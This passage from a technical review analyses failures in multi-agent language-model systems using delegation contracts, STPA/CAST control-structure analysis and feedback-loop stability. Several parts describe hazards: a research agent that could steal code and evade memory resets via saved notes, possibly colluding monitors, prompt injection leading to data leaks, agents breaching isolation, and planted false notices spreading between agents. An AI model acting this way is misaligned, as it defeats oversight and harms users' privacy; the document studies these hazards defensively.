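| Idempotency key | An identifier that stops a repeated request from taking effect twice | One key for each week's order |
| Execution bounds | The time limit, the maximum number of further handoffs, and what to do on failure | Alert the manager if there is no order by Monday noon |

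Two rules give these fields their force. A receiver may not treat a hypothesis as a fact without independent evidence, however confidently the sender wrote it. Delegation also may not expand anyone's permissions. Software outside the language model works out the allowed actions at each handoff, so that

receiver's allowed actions ⊆ sender's allowed actions ∩ original caller's permissions

Ma and colleagues' permission repair worked in much the same way, which is some evidence for this rule. Song has not tested the contract as a whole. The data centre example is a small program without a language model, and the method's other case study uses invented numbers.

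The fields alone would not prevent the failure in the ordering example. The forecasting agent could list 110 units under "known facts", because it read that figure correctly from the record. Song's method requires developers, before relying on a data source, to confirm with its owner what each value means, including its unit and whether it is a forecast or an actual result. They may not infer this from a column's name. A developer who did this would discover that "orders" contained purchases.

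### Whether the receiver should have asked

A sceptic could argue that the receiving agent is at fault for these failures, because a competent agent would have asked about anything unclear. The booking agent, for example, could have asked for the departure airport. The results by Srivastava and colleagues also show that capability matters, since the two models that never lost the field name used the same handoff format as the others.

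This argument works best when something is visibly missing. In the ordering example, 110 units is a plausible figure for weekly sales, so the forecasting agent has no reason to ask about it. The 90 permission runs also showed that agents may not ask even when they have a way to.

Even strong models ask too few questions. In a study by Srivastava and colleagues, orchestrators built agents that depended on requirements a simulated client revealed only when asked. Claude Opus 5 obtained 65% of the requirements, more than any other model, while human developers obtained 83%. When the researchers put all the requirements in the task description, the benchmark scores of Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 rose in all four comparisons, by 6.8 to 19.8 points. The researchers did not test whether these gains exceeded the normal variation between attempts.

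Asking about suspect data can fail even when the receivers are experts. The Mars Climate Orbiter's navigators noticed discrepancies in their data during the flight, but they reported them by email instead of through the formal process, and nobody found the cause in time. If developers want receivers to ask, they should include that duty in the specification, along with who has to answer. Otherwise, an investigator who blames the receiver for not asking is holding it to a duty that nobody assigned.

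### The cost of fixed formats

KQML and FIPA-ACL, two languages for software agents that predate language models, tried to standardise meaning by labelling each message with its purpose, such as "ask" or "tell". They defined these labels by what agents believed and intended, which an outsider could not check. They also relied on vocabularies that experts had to write by hand, and Yuan and colleagues describe them as often too rigid for open-ended settings. Language models can handle requests that no schema anticipated, and a strict format would reduce that flexibility.

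A fixed field can introduce an error. If a status field offers only "reviewed" and "not reviewed", an agent cannot record that one manager likes a proposal but the committee has not seen it. Ma and colleagues do not show that this caused the errors in their customer records, but the risk is a reason to give such fields an "unknown" option and space for a comment.

Adding fields to a delegation message takes little computation. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (Prakash, 2026) adds a deadline, a budget and rules for handling failure, which A2A and MCP lacked. The message grew from 972 to 1,497 bytes, and checking the deadline and budget took less than a millionth of a second. But the success criteria are still ordinary text, which software cannot check reliably, and the receiving agent can misreport how much of the budget it used.

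The larger burden is keeping every agent's format compatible as systems change. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, version 1.0 of A2A renamed its methods and task states, among other changes, so developers had to update programs written for earlier versions or run the old and new versions side by side. In *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols*, Sander, Gidey and colleagues (2026) doubt that any single protocol can be the best at handling varied messages, keeping costs low and being easy to adopt. Two of the nine protocols they classify let agents negotiate a format while running. This reduces how much must be agreed in advance, but two agents could still agree on a field called "orders" and interpret it differently.

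## Control-structure analysis of agent systems

Splitting the "orders" field in two repairs the ordering example, but it does not explain why the forecasting agent had no sales figures. The till recorded sales every week, and anyone in the shop could count the discarded units, but nobody had arranged for either number to reach an agent. A graph of messages cannot show this gap, because it contains only information that was available to some step in the run. Control-structure analysis can show it, because the analyst diagrams who controls what, then checks what information each controller needs and whether it receives it.

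### STAMP and the idea of inadequate control

The approach is based on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which Leveson built on the distinction between reliability and safety. Older techniques treat an accident as a chain of events. For example, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, and the tank bursts and injures someone. Engineers prevent the accident by breaking the chain, for instance by using thicker metal.

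Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue in the *STPA Handbook* that this works only if the parts behave the same way alone as they do together, no feedback loops connect them, and the analyst can examine interactions one pair of parts at a time. The ordering example violates the condition about feedback loops. The three agents that overdrew a shared account violate the condition about pairs, since every pair index was zero.

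STAMP treats safety as a problem of control instead. A controller sends commands to a process and receives feedback about it. It chooses commands using a rule, called the control algorithm, and its beliefs about the process, which Leveson calls its process model. The purchasing agent's control algorithm is to add 10% to the forecast, and its process model in week 5 is that customers want 146 units. An accident happens when the controllers fail to keep the system within its safety constraints, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. They can fail because a part breaks or because a process model is wrong.

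Leveson and Thomas give an example from a flight simulator at the University of Graz, where pilots kept breaking the pedals. The same pedals did not break in the real aircraft. A real aircraft's nose dips slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator's software did not show this, so the pilots braked longer and harder than they needed to. The best repair was to make the software show the dip, because stronger pedals or better-trained pilots would not have supplied the missing feedback.

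Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) concludes from such cases that accidents have no root cause. It attributes them to a control structure that did not enforce a constraint, and argues that preventing the next accident means redesigning that structure. This approach suits interaction failures, but almost any accident fits the description "inadequate control", so no accident could prove the model wrong. Its value depends on whether it leads analysts to repairs they would otherwise miss.

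### Two controllers with conflicting commands

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 and a Boeing 757 collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. Both aircraft had TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and instructs pilots to climb or descend. According to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb, but an air traffic controller told them to descend, and they obeyed the controller. The Boeing's crew also descended, as TCAS had instructed.

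*Engineering a Safer World* points out that the aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS or both had followed the air traffic controller. The commands were dangerous only in combination, because TCAS and the air traffic controller both influenced the aircraft's paths and nothing coordinated them.

The Überlingen collision was not an interaction failure in the strict sense. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, Skyguide, the Swiss company responsible for air traffic control, accepted that it had not been running its controller training and safety management properly. But German investigators also found that the international rules on how pilots should react to advisories from the onboard collision-avoidance system were ambiguous, and that regulators and manufacturers had interpreted them differently.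 Replacing the controller would not have settled whether the next crew should follow the controller or the advisory.

*Engineering a Safer World* distinguishes overlaps, where two controllers influence one process, from boundaries between processes that different controllers run. At one steelworks, a signal that told transport workers the state of the blast furnace stayed broken because the furnace and transport departments each waited for the other to fix it. The book also cites a steel industry study in which 67% of technical incidents with material damage happened in areas where several groups worked, although these were a small share of all work areas.

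Control over agents can easily overlap in agent systems. For example, an orchestrator and a safety monitor might both be able to command the same two worker agents. The orchestrator tells them to move customer records to a new database, and the monitor, noticing an error, tells them to restore the old one. Either command is safe if both workers follow it, but if each worker follows a different one, records may end up in both databases or in neither.

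### Analysing the ordering example before it fails

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) uses STAMP to look for hazards before an accident. It has four steps.

#### Losses and hazards

The analyst first lists the losses that the people affected want to avoid, then the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will cause a loss in the worst circumstances. It must be something the designers can prevent, and it must not name a component. "The forecasting agent is wrong" would not qualify, because it assumes where the cause lies. Turning each hazard around gives a constraint:

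| Loss | Hazard | System constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The shop loses money on discarded stock | The week's stock exceeds what customers will buy by more than 50 units | Stock must not exceed what customers will buy by more than 50 units |
| The shop loses sales | The week's stock is less than customers want | Stock must cover what customers want |

Listing the second loss matters. Without it, an analyst could satisfy the first constraint by having the purchasing agent order nothing.

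#### The control structure

Next, the analyst draws the control structure, with controllers above the processes they control. Downward arrows are commands and upward arrows are feedback. Controllers can also exchange other information sideways. An arrow means only that a command or report can travel that way, not that the recipient will obey a command, and language models may not.

Suppose the shop's manager set both agents' rules and can change them. The control diagram then has these arrows:

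| From | To | What passes | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Both agents | Their rules | Command |
| Purchasing agent | Shop's stock, through the supplier | The weekly order | Command |
| Forecasting agent | Purchasing agent | The forecast | Sideways information |
| Purchasing agent | Forecasting agent, through the order record | Last week's order | Sideways information that the forecasting agent treats as feedback |
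| Till | No agent | Units sold | Missing feedback |
| Waste count | No agent | Units discarded | Missing feedback |

The only figure that returns to the agents is a copy of the purchasing agent's own command. The warning light at Three Mile Island had the same flaw: it showed that the valve had received the command to close, not whether it had closed. Leveson and Thomas note that drawing a control structure sometimes makes a flaw obvious, and here the missing arrows are visible before anyone examines a run. This example is an easy test, though, because it has only two agents and the fault is already known.

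#### Unsafe control actions

The analyst then takes each command and asks how it could create a hazard. STPA considers four possibilities, shown here for the weekly order:

| How the command is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The purchasing agent places no order when the shop has no stock for the coming week |
| The controller gives it | The purchasing agent orders 161 units when customers will buy 100 |
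| The controller gives it too early, too late or out of order | The purchasing agent orders after the supplier's deadline, and the shop opens with empty shelves |
| The command lasts too long or stops too soon | Does not apply, because each order is a single act. A standing order could continue after demand had fallen |

Each entry has to state the real circumstances, because an order of 161 units would be safe in a week when customers wanted 155. It should not mention what the agent believes, as in "The purchasing agent orders 161 units because it believes demand is 146", because that includes an explanation, which belongs in the last step.

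Leveson and Thomas say that these four categories are provably complete. The categories cover the ways a command can be unsafe, but the analyst still has to think of the circumstances that make it unsafe. For example, the Überlingen controller's instruction to descend looks harmless until the analyst adds "while TCAS is telling the other aircraft to descend".

#### Loss scenarios

In the last step, the analyst works backwards from each unsafe command to its possible causes. The controller may have broken down, followed a bad rule, received an unsafe command from another controller, or believed something false. The analyst also considers cases where the command was right but was not delivered correctly, for example if the supplier received the same order twice.

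The purchasing agent in week 5 was working and applied its rule correctly, so the analyst turns to its belief that customers wanted 146 units. Leveson and Thomas list four ways in which a controller's beliefs can go wrong. Cases from earlier sections illustrate each of them:

| Problem with the feedback | Case |
|---|---|
| It is incorrect | Navigators of the Mars Climate Orbiter received thruster data in the wrong unit |
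| It is correct, but the controller misreads or ignores it | Agents in the AI Village kept looking for a contact list after humans told them it did not exist |
| It arrives late | An agent placed a group's food order before one user's request had reached it |
| It does not exist | No agent in the shop received sales or waste figures |

The purchasing agent got its figure from the forecasting agent, which got it from the record of week 4's order. Since till sales and waste never reached the forecasting agent, nothing could correct the figure. The scenario also involves misreading, because the record was accurate and the forecasting agent took orders for demand. STPA does not force the analyst to choose between these explanations. Both go into the scenario, and both point to the same safety constraint:

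> The forecasting agent must estimate demand from the units sold and discarded in the latest week, and never from the shop's own orders.

This constraint includes waste because sales alone can understate demand. If the shop sells 100 units, demand may have been 100, or the shop may have run out. Leftover stock shows that it did not run out, so if the shop ordered 110 units, sold 100 and discarded 10, the forecasting agent can conclude that demand was 100.

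Developers could meet the constraint in different ways, such as connecting the forecasting agent to the till and the waste count, or adding both figures to the shared record in clearly separate fields. In case the first constraint fails, they could also add a second one requiring software to hold any order that exceeds last week's sales by more than 50 units and alert the manager. The second constraint would have stopped the order in week 5, whatever had caused it.

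Analyzing each component separately would have missed all this. Failure mode and effects analysis, a standard technique, lists how each part can fail and what would follow. For the forecasting agent, the list might include a crash, an arithmetic error or an invented number, none of which happened.

### Investigating an accident with CAST

CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) applies the same model after an accident. According to *Engineering a Safer World*, the investigator first identifies the constraints that the system violated, then works out why the controls meant to enforce them failed. The investigation covers every level, from equipment to managers and regulators. At each level, the investigator asks why actions that proved unsafe had seemed reasonable at the time.

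The book's main example is an accident in April 1994, when two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The weather was clear, the pilots were highly experienced, and the identification equipment was apparently working. Someone looking for a person to blame would settle on the pilots or the crew of the surveillance aircraft tracking the area.

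Explaining why the failure happened requires looking at how people and organizations coordinated. A surveillance officer thought she was responsible only for aircraft south of the 36th parallel, while the controller for the area to the north thought the officer was tracking aircraft there too. The Army and the Air Force controlled their flights from different bases, and the commander they shared was far above both in the hierarchy. An officer essential to communication between them had left after the mission changed, and nobody took over those duties. Investigators identified 130 factors, but the military court-martialled only one person, who was acquitted.

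Leveson concludes that learning more about an accident makes it harder to hold one person or part responsible and easier to prevent the next accident. The point about responsibility fits interaction failures well. It is less certain that learning more makes them easier to prevent, because a list of 130 factors does not show which to fix first.

In the ordering example, the investigator would ask why the forecasting agent's rule had seemed reasonable. The rule was correct until the purchasing agent added a margin, so that orders no longer matched sales. *Engineering a Safer World* calls this asynchronous evolution, meaning that one part of a system changes and the parts that depend on it do not. The investigator would also ask why the margin had seemed reasonable (it protected the shop from running out), and why the people who threw the stock away could not reduce the next order. The reason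 they could not might be how the shop divides its staff's duties, which no agent's trace would record.

CAST is designed not to assign responsibility. Leveson accepts that analyses based on STAMP will probably be of little use in lawsuits, since they do not blame a particular person or group. Du and Chen therefore present Audita's signed records as evidence for two separate inquiries, one into how the accident happened and one into who was responsible and to what extent. This division is sensible because the shop's insurer needs to know who should pay for the waste, while an engineer can repair the shop's system without knowing that.

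Nobody appears to have published a CAST study of an incident involving AI agents. MIT's list of research on STAMP includes recent CAST studies of a naval shipyard, an error involving laboratory data and a hypothetical helicopter accident, but none of an AI agent. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes a different framework, in which investigators look for factors in the agent's system and in its context. If malicious text on a web page makes an agent send private data to a stranger, for example, one factor is that the system did not filter its inputs well enough, and another is the page. This produces a list of factors, some of them outside the agent, but no diagram of who was supposed to control what.

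The Hugging Face attack would be a good candidate for a first study. An analyst using CAST would ask who was responsible for keeping the agents isolated from each other, whether anyone had told the package store's developers about that constraint, and what feedback would have revealed that the agents were exchanging messages. Evaluators have already examined the agents' reasoning in detail, but these questions are about the people and software around the agents.

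### Applications to AI systems

Researchers have used STPA on AI systems more often than CAST. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA to a language model agent that does research inside an AI company and might try to steal the company's code. Two other models monitor the agent, a human auditor inspects suspicious work, and software passes information among them and resets the agent's memory.

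In one of the unsafe control actions Mylius found, the agent could write notes to the company's file store and read them after a memory reset. The reset would work if tested alone, and the agent needs the file store for its job, but together they defeat the purpose of the reset. Mylius also considers a shutdown that comes too late and an audit that wrongly reports malicious work as trustworthy. These hazards depend on timing and feedback as well as on the agent. They are not interaction failures in the strict sense, because the agent in the scenario may itself be malicious.

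Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that less structured methods may miss. Leveson and Thomas make the stronger claim that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and many more. They are among the method's main developers, so independent comparisons would be more convincing.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) turns the results of an adapted STPA into rules that software can enforce. Its example is a calendar agent with three tools, for listing events, changing events and sending email. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at a time that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails colleagues an explanation that reveals the appointment. Each tool works as intended, so checking them one at a time would find nothing wrong. The leak happens because information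 from the tool that reads the calendar reaches the tool that sends email.

The researchers began with what the user and the other attendees value, such as privacy and prompt notice, and turned these values into losses and then requirements. From the requirements they wrote two precise rules:

- An email must not contain information that is private from its recipient.
- After every change to an event, the agent must immediately send one email to each attendee.

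Software outside the agent would check each tool call against the rules and block it, allow it, require a further call, or ask the user. Doshi and colleagues tested the idea in Alloy, a language for describing a system so that a program can search its possible behaviours. Without the rules, the search quickly found sequences that leaked private data. With them, it found none among all sequences up to a fixed length, and the agent could still reschedule meetings.

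This is stronger evidence than a list of hazards, but it concerns a model of an agent, not a running agent. The rules also depend on accurate labels for what is private, which tools do not yet reliably supply. The adapted procedure also goes from losses to requirements without drawing a control structure, so it can block a harmful flow of information but has no step for finding a missing one, which the ordering example needs.

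*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) compares STPA with two related methods by applying all three to a coding agent inside a fictional AI company. Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) starts from documents that describe how a system is supposed to work. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) traces how ordinary variation in daily work can add up to a hazard.

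| Method | What the analyst examines | What it revealed in the comparison | What it could reveal in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| STECA | Plans and policies | Published rules named someone who could expand the agent's use, but nobody who could reduce it | The plan names no source of sales figures |
| STPA | Commands and feedback | A valid command can come too late to help | Orders rise because sales never reach the forecasting agent |
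| FRAM | Variation in everyday work | Safeguards can gradually lose their accuracy and independence | Staff upload the till's figures a little later each month, until forecasts use old data |

The researchers set aside fault trees, which trace an accident back to combinations of failed parts, and failure mode and effects analysis. Neither suits a hazard that develops gradually while every part works. Because the researchers reconstructed the company from public documents, a controller they found missing might exist but be undisclosed. The comparison is more useful for choosing a method than for judging any company. STPA's diagram is the most direct of the three for an interaction failure that has already happened, while FRAM would be better for finding out why a system that worked for months slowly stopped working.

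### Limits of the method

Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts using the same documents could draw different control structures and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for such methods, which are meant to make the analyst's judgements open to inspection. In the ordering example, one analyst might put the forecasting agent above the purchasing agent because the forecast largely determines the order. Leveson and Thomas argue that such mistakes rarely matter, because a problem that the analyst misses among the commands will reappear among the feedback. Leaving the till outside the system boundary would be a more serious error, because the analyst might then never notice the missing feedback.

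The work also grows quickly. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate that a system with 5 components and 20 commands can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. They warn of exponential growth, but these figures are only 4 and 16 times the number of commands. Still, commands can multiply faster than agents. If each of ten agents can instruct every other, there are at least 90 commands and, at the same ratio, 1,440 loss scenarios. The effort can still be worthwhile. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose early repair would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

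Language models can draft parts of an STPA. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) had models from five companies carry out STPA and obtained 45 to 183 unsafe control actions per system. An early version of their tool reported total disagreement between models, but only because the models used different names for the same controllers. When the researchers compared items by meaning instead of by shared words, agreement on most kinds of item rose by 43 to 61 percentage points. They warn that such tools can cite safety standards that do not exist, so an engineer has to check the results.

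STPA considers the worst case and leaves the analyst to rank scenarios, without estimating how likely each one is. Leveson and Thomas defend this by arguing that software, unlike a worn part, does not fail at random, so a failure rate would mean little. Carlucci and colleagues add that rare catastrophes leave no record from which to calculate a rate. But many agent failures are neither rare nor catastrophic, and developers can rerun those systems hundreds of times. A loss scenario for such a failure is best treated as a hypothesis, which the analyst can test by supplying the missing feedback, rerunning the system and measuring how often the harm still occurs. A diagram also cannot show whether an error grows or dies out as it travels around a loop, which depends on the loop gain.

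Agents that create other agents cause a more basic problem, because the diagram is out of date as soon as a new agent starts. One solution is to draw a single box for all the workers, much as Leveson and Thomas group several pilots into a "flight crew". This keeps the diagram small but hides whatever happens inside the box. A diagram of the Hugging Face incident with one box for "agents under test" would have left out the message board. An analyst who groups agents should therefore add at least one arrow from the box back to itself and list every channel the arrow could represent, including files, memory and shared tools.

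Few studies have tested the method on several language model agents that influence one another. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, observe that each AI in a system might operate exactly as trained and still create a hazard. But they analyse a simple control loop and say they have not fully addressed systems with several AI agents or without a single controller. Doshi and colleagues' example has one agent. Mylius's example comes closest because it includes two separate models that monitor the agent, one of which might collude with it, but nobody ran the system it describes.

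## Stability of feedback loops between agents

An analyst can use control theory, the branch of engineering that studies feedback, to work out how fast errors grow in the ordering agents' loop and whether the growth would stop by itself. To do this, the analyst needs to quantify how strongly each part of the loop responds to a change in its input.

### Loop gain

In a feedback loop, a part's output travels through other parts and comes back as its input. Loop gain is the factor by which one trip around the loop multiplies a small deviation. With a gain of 1.1, a deviation of 10 units returns as 11, then as 12.1, and keeps growing. With a gain of 0.5, it returns as 5, then as 2.5, and dies out. With a negative gain, the deviation returns with the opposite sign. For example, an order that is too large leads to one that is too small.

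A loop is stable if small deviations die out. If each pass around the loop multiplies the deviation by a fixed number, the loop is stable when that number is between −1 and 1.

The loop gain is the product of the gains of the parts. The forecasting agent copies any change in the order record, so its gain is 1. The purchasing agent passes on 1.1 times any change in the forecast, so the loop gain is 1.1. Feedback between pricing algorithms works the same way, and the two booksellers' programs had a gain of 0.9983 × 1.27, or about 1.27.

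### Stable loops that still do harm

Suppose a developer has the forecasting agent use both sources of information. It gives the order record a weight of w and the till, which shows sales of 100, a weight of 1 − w. The purchasing agent still adds 10%:

next order = 1.1 × [w × last order + (1 − w) × 100]

If x is the number of units ordered beyond the 100 that customers buy, this becomes

next x = 1.1w × x + 10

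Each week the margin adds 10 new units of excess, and the loop returns 1.1w times the previous week's excess, so the loop gain is g = 1.1w. If g is below 1, the excess settles at 10/(1 − g). If g is above 1, which happens when w is greater than 1/1.1, or about 0.91, orders grow without limit.

| Weight on the order record | Loop gain | Weekly orders | Harm within ten weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 110 every week | No |
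| 0.5 | 0.55 | Settle near 122 | No |
| 0.8 | 0.88 | Settle near 183 | Yes, from week 8 |
| 0.91 (exactly 1/1.1) | 1 | Rise by 10 units a week | Yes, from week 6 |
| 1 | 1.1 | Rise by 10% a week | Yes, from week 5 |

At a weight of 0.8 the loop is stable, but the shop ends up throwing away 83 units a week. Any weight above about 0.73 eventually takes the order past 150 units, the point at which the shop discards more than 50. Conversely, if the forecasting agent relies entirely on the record and the margin is only 3%, the loop is unstable, but the order has reached only 134 units by week 10. This system would pass a ten-week test, although the order would cross the 150-unit limit in week 14.

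Stability analysis also shows that having the forecasting agent read the till is a safer repair than having the purchasing agent drop its margin, although both looked equally good in the baseline tests. Reading the till lowers the loop gain to 0, so a wrong entry in the order record has no effect on later orders. Dropping the margin lowers the gain only to 1. Orders then stay at 100 as long as nothing disturbs them, but if someone enters 160 in the record by mistake, the agents will order 160 units every week from then on.

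### Why the gain cannot be split between the agents

Each agent's gain depends on the units of its inputs and outputs, so the purchasing agent can't be blamed just because it is the only one with a gain above 1. If the forecasting agent reported demand in cases of ten and the purchasing agent converted it back, their gains would be 0.1 and 11. The product would still be 1.1, and orders would grow exactly as before.

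Loop gain is the product of the two agents' gains, so changing either agent's gain by a given percentage changes the loop gain by the same percentage. In the original example, cutting either agent's gain by just over 9% makes the loop stable. Loop gain therefore gives no basis for assigning more of the fault to one agent.

The agents do differ in their effect on waste, because the margin also supplies the 10 units that the loop magnifies. With a weight of 0.8, orders settle near 183. Halving the margin to 5% lowers the loop gain to 0.84, and orders settle near 131. Lowering the weight to 0.764 instead gives the same loop gain, but orders settle near 163, which is still harmful. The developer can use this comparison to choose the change that saves more stock, but not to determine which agent was at fault.

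### Delay

In the ordering example, delay only slows the growth. If the order record took two weeks to reach the forecasting agent instead of one, orders would rise by 10% every two weeks.

Delay is more dangerous when feedback is corrective. Suppose an agent in another shop repeats last week's order minus the latest surplus it knows about, and counts a shortage as a negative surplus. Orders match demand until a single excess of 20 units in week 1. What follows depends on how old the agent's figures are:

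| Age of the surplus figure | Excess in each week |
|---|---|
| Current | 20, 0, 0, 0, … |
| One week old | 20, 20, 0, −20, −20, 0, 20, … |
| Two weeks old | 20, 20, 20, 0, −20, −40, −40, −20, 20, 60, 80, … |

The agent follows the same rule in every row. With current figures it corrects the error at once, but with figures two weeks old it keeps correcting errors that have already changed, so the swings grow. If the agent subtracted only half of the two-week-old surplus, the swings would die out.

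In the Beer Game, deliveries take time and most players never see customer demand. Long and colleagues cite earlier research showing that forecasting rules, lead times and information sharing all affect how much orders amplify. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* tested language model agents and found that sharing information reduced the variance of orders in all four configurations.

### The small-gain condition

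Most agents do not multiply their input by a fixed number. Control theorists therefore define a part's gain by its worst case. As Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity and Interaction Quality of a Heterogeneous Multi-Agent System*, write it, the gain of a part P is

‖P‖ = the largest possible value of ‖Pu‖ / ‖u‖

where u is any sequence of inputs other than all zeros, Pu is the resulting sequence of outputs, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared values. The small-gain theorem states that a loop of two stable parts, P and C, is stable if ‖P‖ × ‖C‖ < 1.

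The theorem is useful because the analyst needs only an upper limit on each part's response. *Compositional Small-Gain and Small-Phase Stability Analysis* (Ponomarev, 2026) explains how to combine these limits in larger systems. The limits are multiplied for parts that follow one another, and added for parts that work side by side if their outputs are added together.

The small-gain condition is sufficient but not necessary for stability. It depends only on the size of each response, not on its timing or whether it increases or reduces the error. For example, the loop with the agent that corrected its orders using current figures settles within a week. But that agent adds each correction to its last order, so a steady stream of small corrections could add up to any amount. Its gain therefore has no finite limit, and the small-gain theorem cannot show that the loop is stable. Ponomarev combines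 the small-gain condition with a second condition, based on the timing of the parts' responses, that can show some loops with a large gain to be stable.

A product above 1 therefore usually means only that the analyst has not shown the loop to be stable. The ordering example is simple enough to allow a firmer conclusion. Every trip around the loop multiplies the deviation by the same positive number, so a gain of 1 is the exact boundary between stability and instability.

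### Networks of agents

When many agents affect one another, the analyst puts the gains in a matrix M. The entry in row i and column j is the change in agent i's next output per unit change in agent j's output. The spectral radius, ρ(M), is the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue of M. In the long run, it is the factor by which deviations grow per step. The network is stable if ρ(M) < 1. This condition is exact if the agents respond in fixed proportion, and sufficient if the entries are only upper limits.

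For the two ordering agents, ρ(M) = √(1.1w). The square root appears because a trip around the loop takes two steps. When w = 1, deviations grow by a factor of about 1.049 per step, or 1.1 per trip.

Larger networks can be unstable even if every loop in them would be stable on its own. Suppose each of three agents passes 60% of any deviation to each of the other two. A loop between any two has a gain of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and a loop through all three has a gain of 0.216. Deviations would die out in either kind of loop alone. But every agent receives deviations from two others at once, so ρ(M) = 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, and deviations grow by 20% per step. An investigator who tested the agents only in pairs would miss this instability.

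A low spectral radius does not rule out large errors, either. In a one-way chain it is always 0, because nothing returns to its source, but errors can still grow from one stage to the next. *AIM-Bench* (2025), a test of language models as inventory managers, measures this growth by dividing the variability of demand at one stage by that at the stage before. If the ratio were 2 at each of three links, the last firm would see eight times as much variation as the first. Long and colleagues' agents varied their orders even when demand did not change, and this randomness would also raise the ratio, so the ratio does not measure amplification alone.

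### How false statements spread

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, apply this mathematics to language model agents by tracking how many of them rely on a false statement. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i relies on it in round t. In their model, an agent drops the statement at a rate δ and picks it up with probability β from each agent it reads that relies on it. The matrix A has a 1 wherever one agent reads another's output. While few agents rely on the statement,

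s(t + 1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA] s(t)

where I is the identity matrix. The growth factor per round is 1 − δ + βρ(A), so the statement spreads at first if βρ(A) > δ.

To estimate β and δ, the researchers planted a random codeword in groups of five agents and checked which outputs repeated it over five rounds, with 20 trials per arrangement. The table adds the spectral radius and growth factor that follow from their definitions:

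| Arrangement | β | δ | ρ(A) | Growth factor | Agents repeating the codeword at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One central agent and four others | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | 2.34 | 100% |
| Every agent reads every other | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 2.46 | 98.2% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.995 | 92.0% |

The codeword reached 92% of the agents in the chain, although the formula predicts that it will slowly disappear. The agents passed it on with high probability, so no loop was necessary. The model's curves matched the data closely, but this is weak support because the researchers fitted two parameters to only four points for each arrangement.

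In systems built with six popular frameworks, they also planted a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source. Every agent came to rely on it in five of the six, including in systems with a reviewer, and 89.2% of agents did in the sixth. Where the notice started mattered a great deal in systems with a central agent. With LangGraph, it affected 100% of agents if it started with the supervisor but 9.7% if it started with a worker. The growth factor is the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference.

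Xie and colleagues then added software that checked messages between agents. In one system with a supervisor, the software's strictest setting cut the fitted β from 0.42 to 0.04 and the final share of affected agents from 80% to 4%. The fitted δ was 0, so βρ(A) was still greater than δ. According to the formula, the statement was still spreading, but too slowly to matter in a short run, like the orders with a 3% margin. The researchers describe their criterion as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

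The model is best suited to cases where agents amplify somebody's error. It would have no error to track in the ordering example, where every recorded figure matches what the shop ordered.

### A shared stability budget

Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, study an AI agent that adjusts the controller of a physical system while it runs. Left alone, the system returns to its target at a rate γ. The agent's activity uses up some of this rate, and the system is certain to be stable if some is left over. For an agent that tunes its controller and switches between controllers, the remainder is

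λ = γ − pa − bτ − (ln ν)/T

Here, a is how fast the agent tunes the controller, τ is the total delay, T is the average time between switches, and ν is the largest factor by which a switch can multiply the measure of the deviation. The constants p and b convert tuning speed and delay into lost stability. The full condition also has terms for an agent that changes its own goals or rearranges its workflow.

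They simulated two cases:

| | Slow changes, short delay | Fast changes, long delay |
|---|---|---|
| Available rate, γ | 0.609 | 0.609 |
| Used by tuning | 0.120 | 2.800 |
| Used by delay | 0.075 | 0.500 |
| Used by switching | 0.197 | 1.971 |
| Remainder, λ | +0.217 | −4.662 |

The system settled in the first case and ran out of control in the second. Eslami and Yu conclude that the sign of λ reliably warns of instability, but they prove only that a positive λ guarantees stability. With a negative λ, the system could be stable or unstable. The two cases are also too far apart to test the boundary. The simulation contained no language model, and Eslami and Yu acknowledge that the constants may be hard to estimate for one.

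Eslami and Yu analyze a single agent, but they draw a consequence for several. If one agent tunes the controller, another switches it and a third causes delays, no agent can in general check the condition by itself. Suppose each used 0.25 of the 0.609 available. Any two would leave the system stable, but all three together would exceed the limit. Unless someone had assigned each agent a share beforehand, an investigator could not say which had used too much. Eslami and Yu propose a shared budget or a supervisor that regulates the agents together.

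Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of language models in control systems, recommend keeping the model out of the fast loop altogether. A conventional controller runs the system, and the language model occasionally changes its settings. They write each setting as the ideal value plus an error, e. If a change in the settings alters the controller's action by at most K times as much, then

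‖change in action‖ ≤ K‖e‖

A controller that tolerates small disturbances will keep the system within limits that depend on the size of the disturbance e. Familiar control methods also handle slow answers from language models, which act like delays, and failed calls, which act like lost messages.

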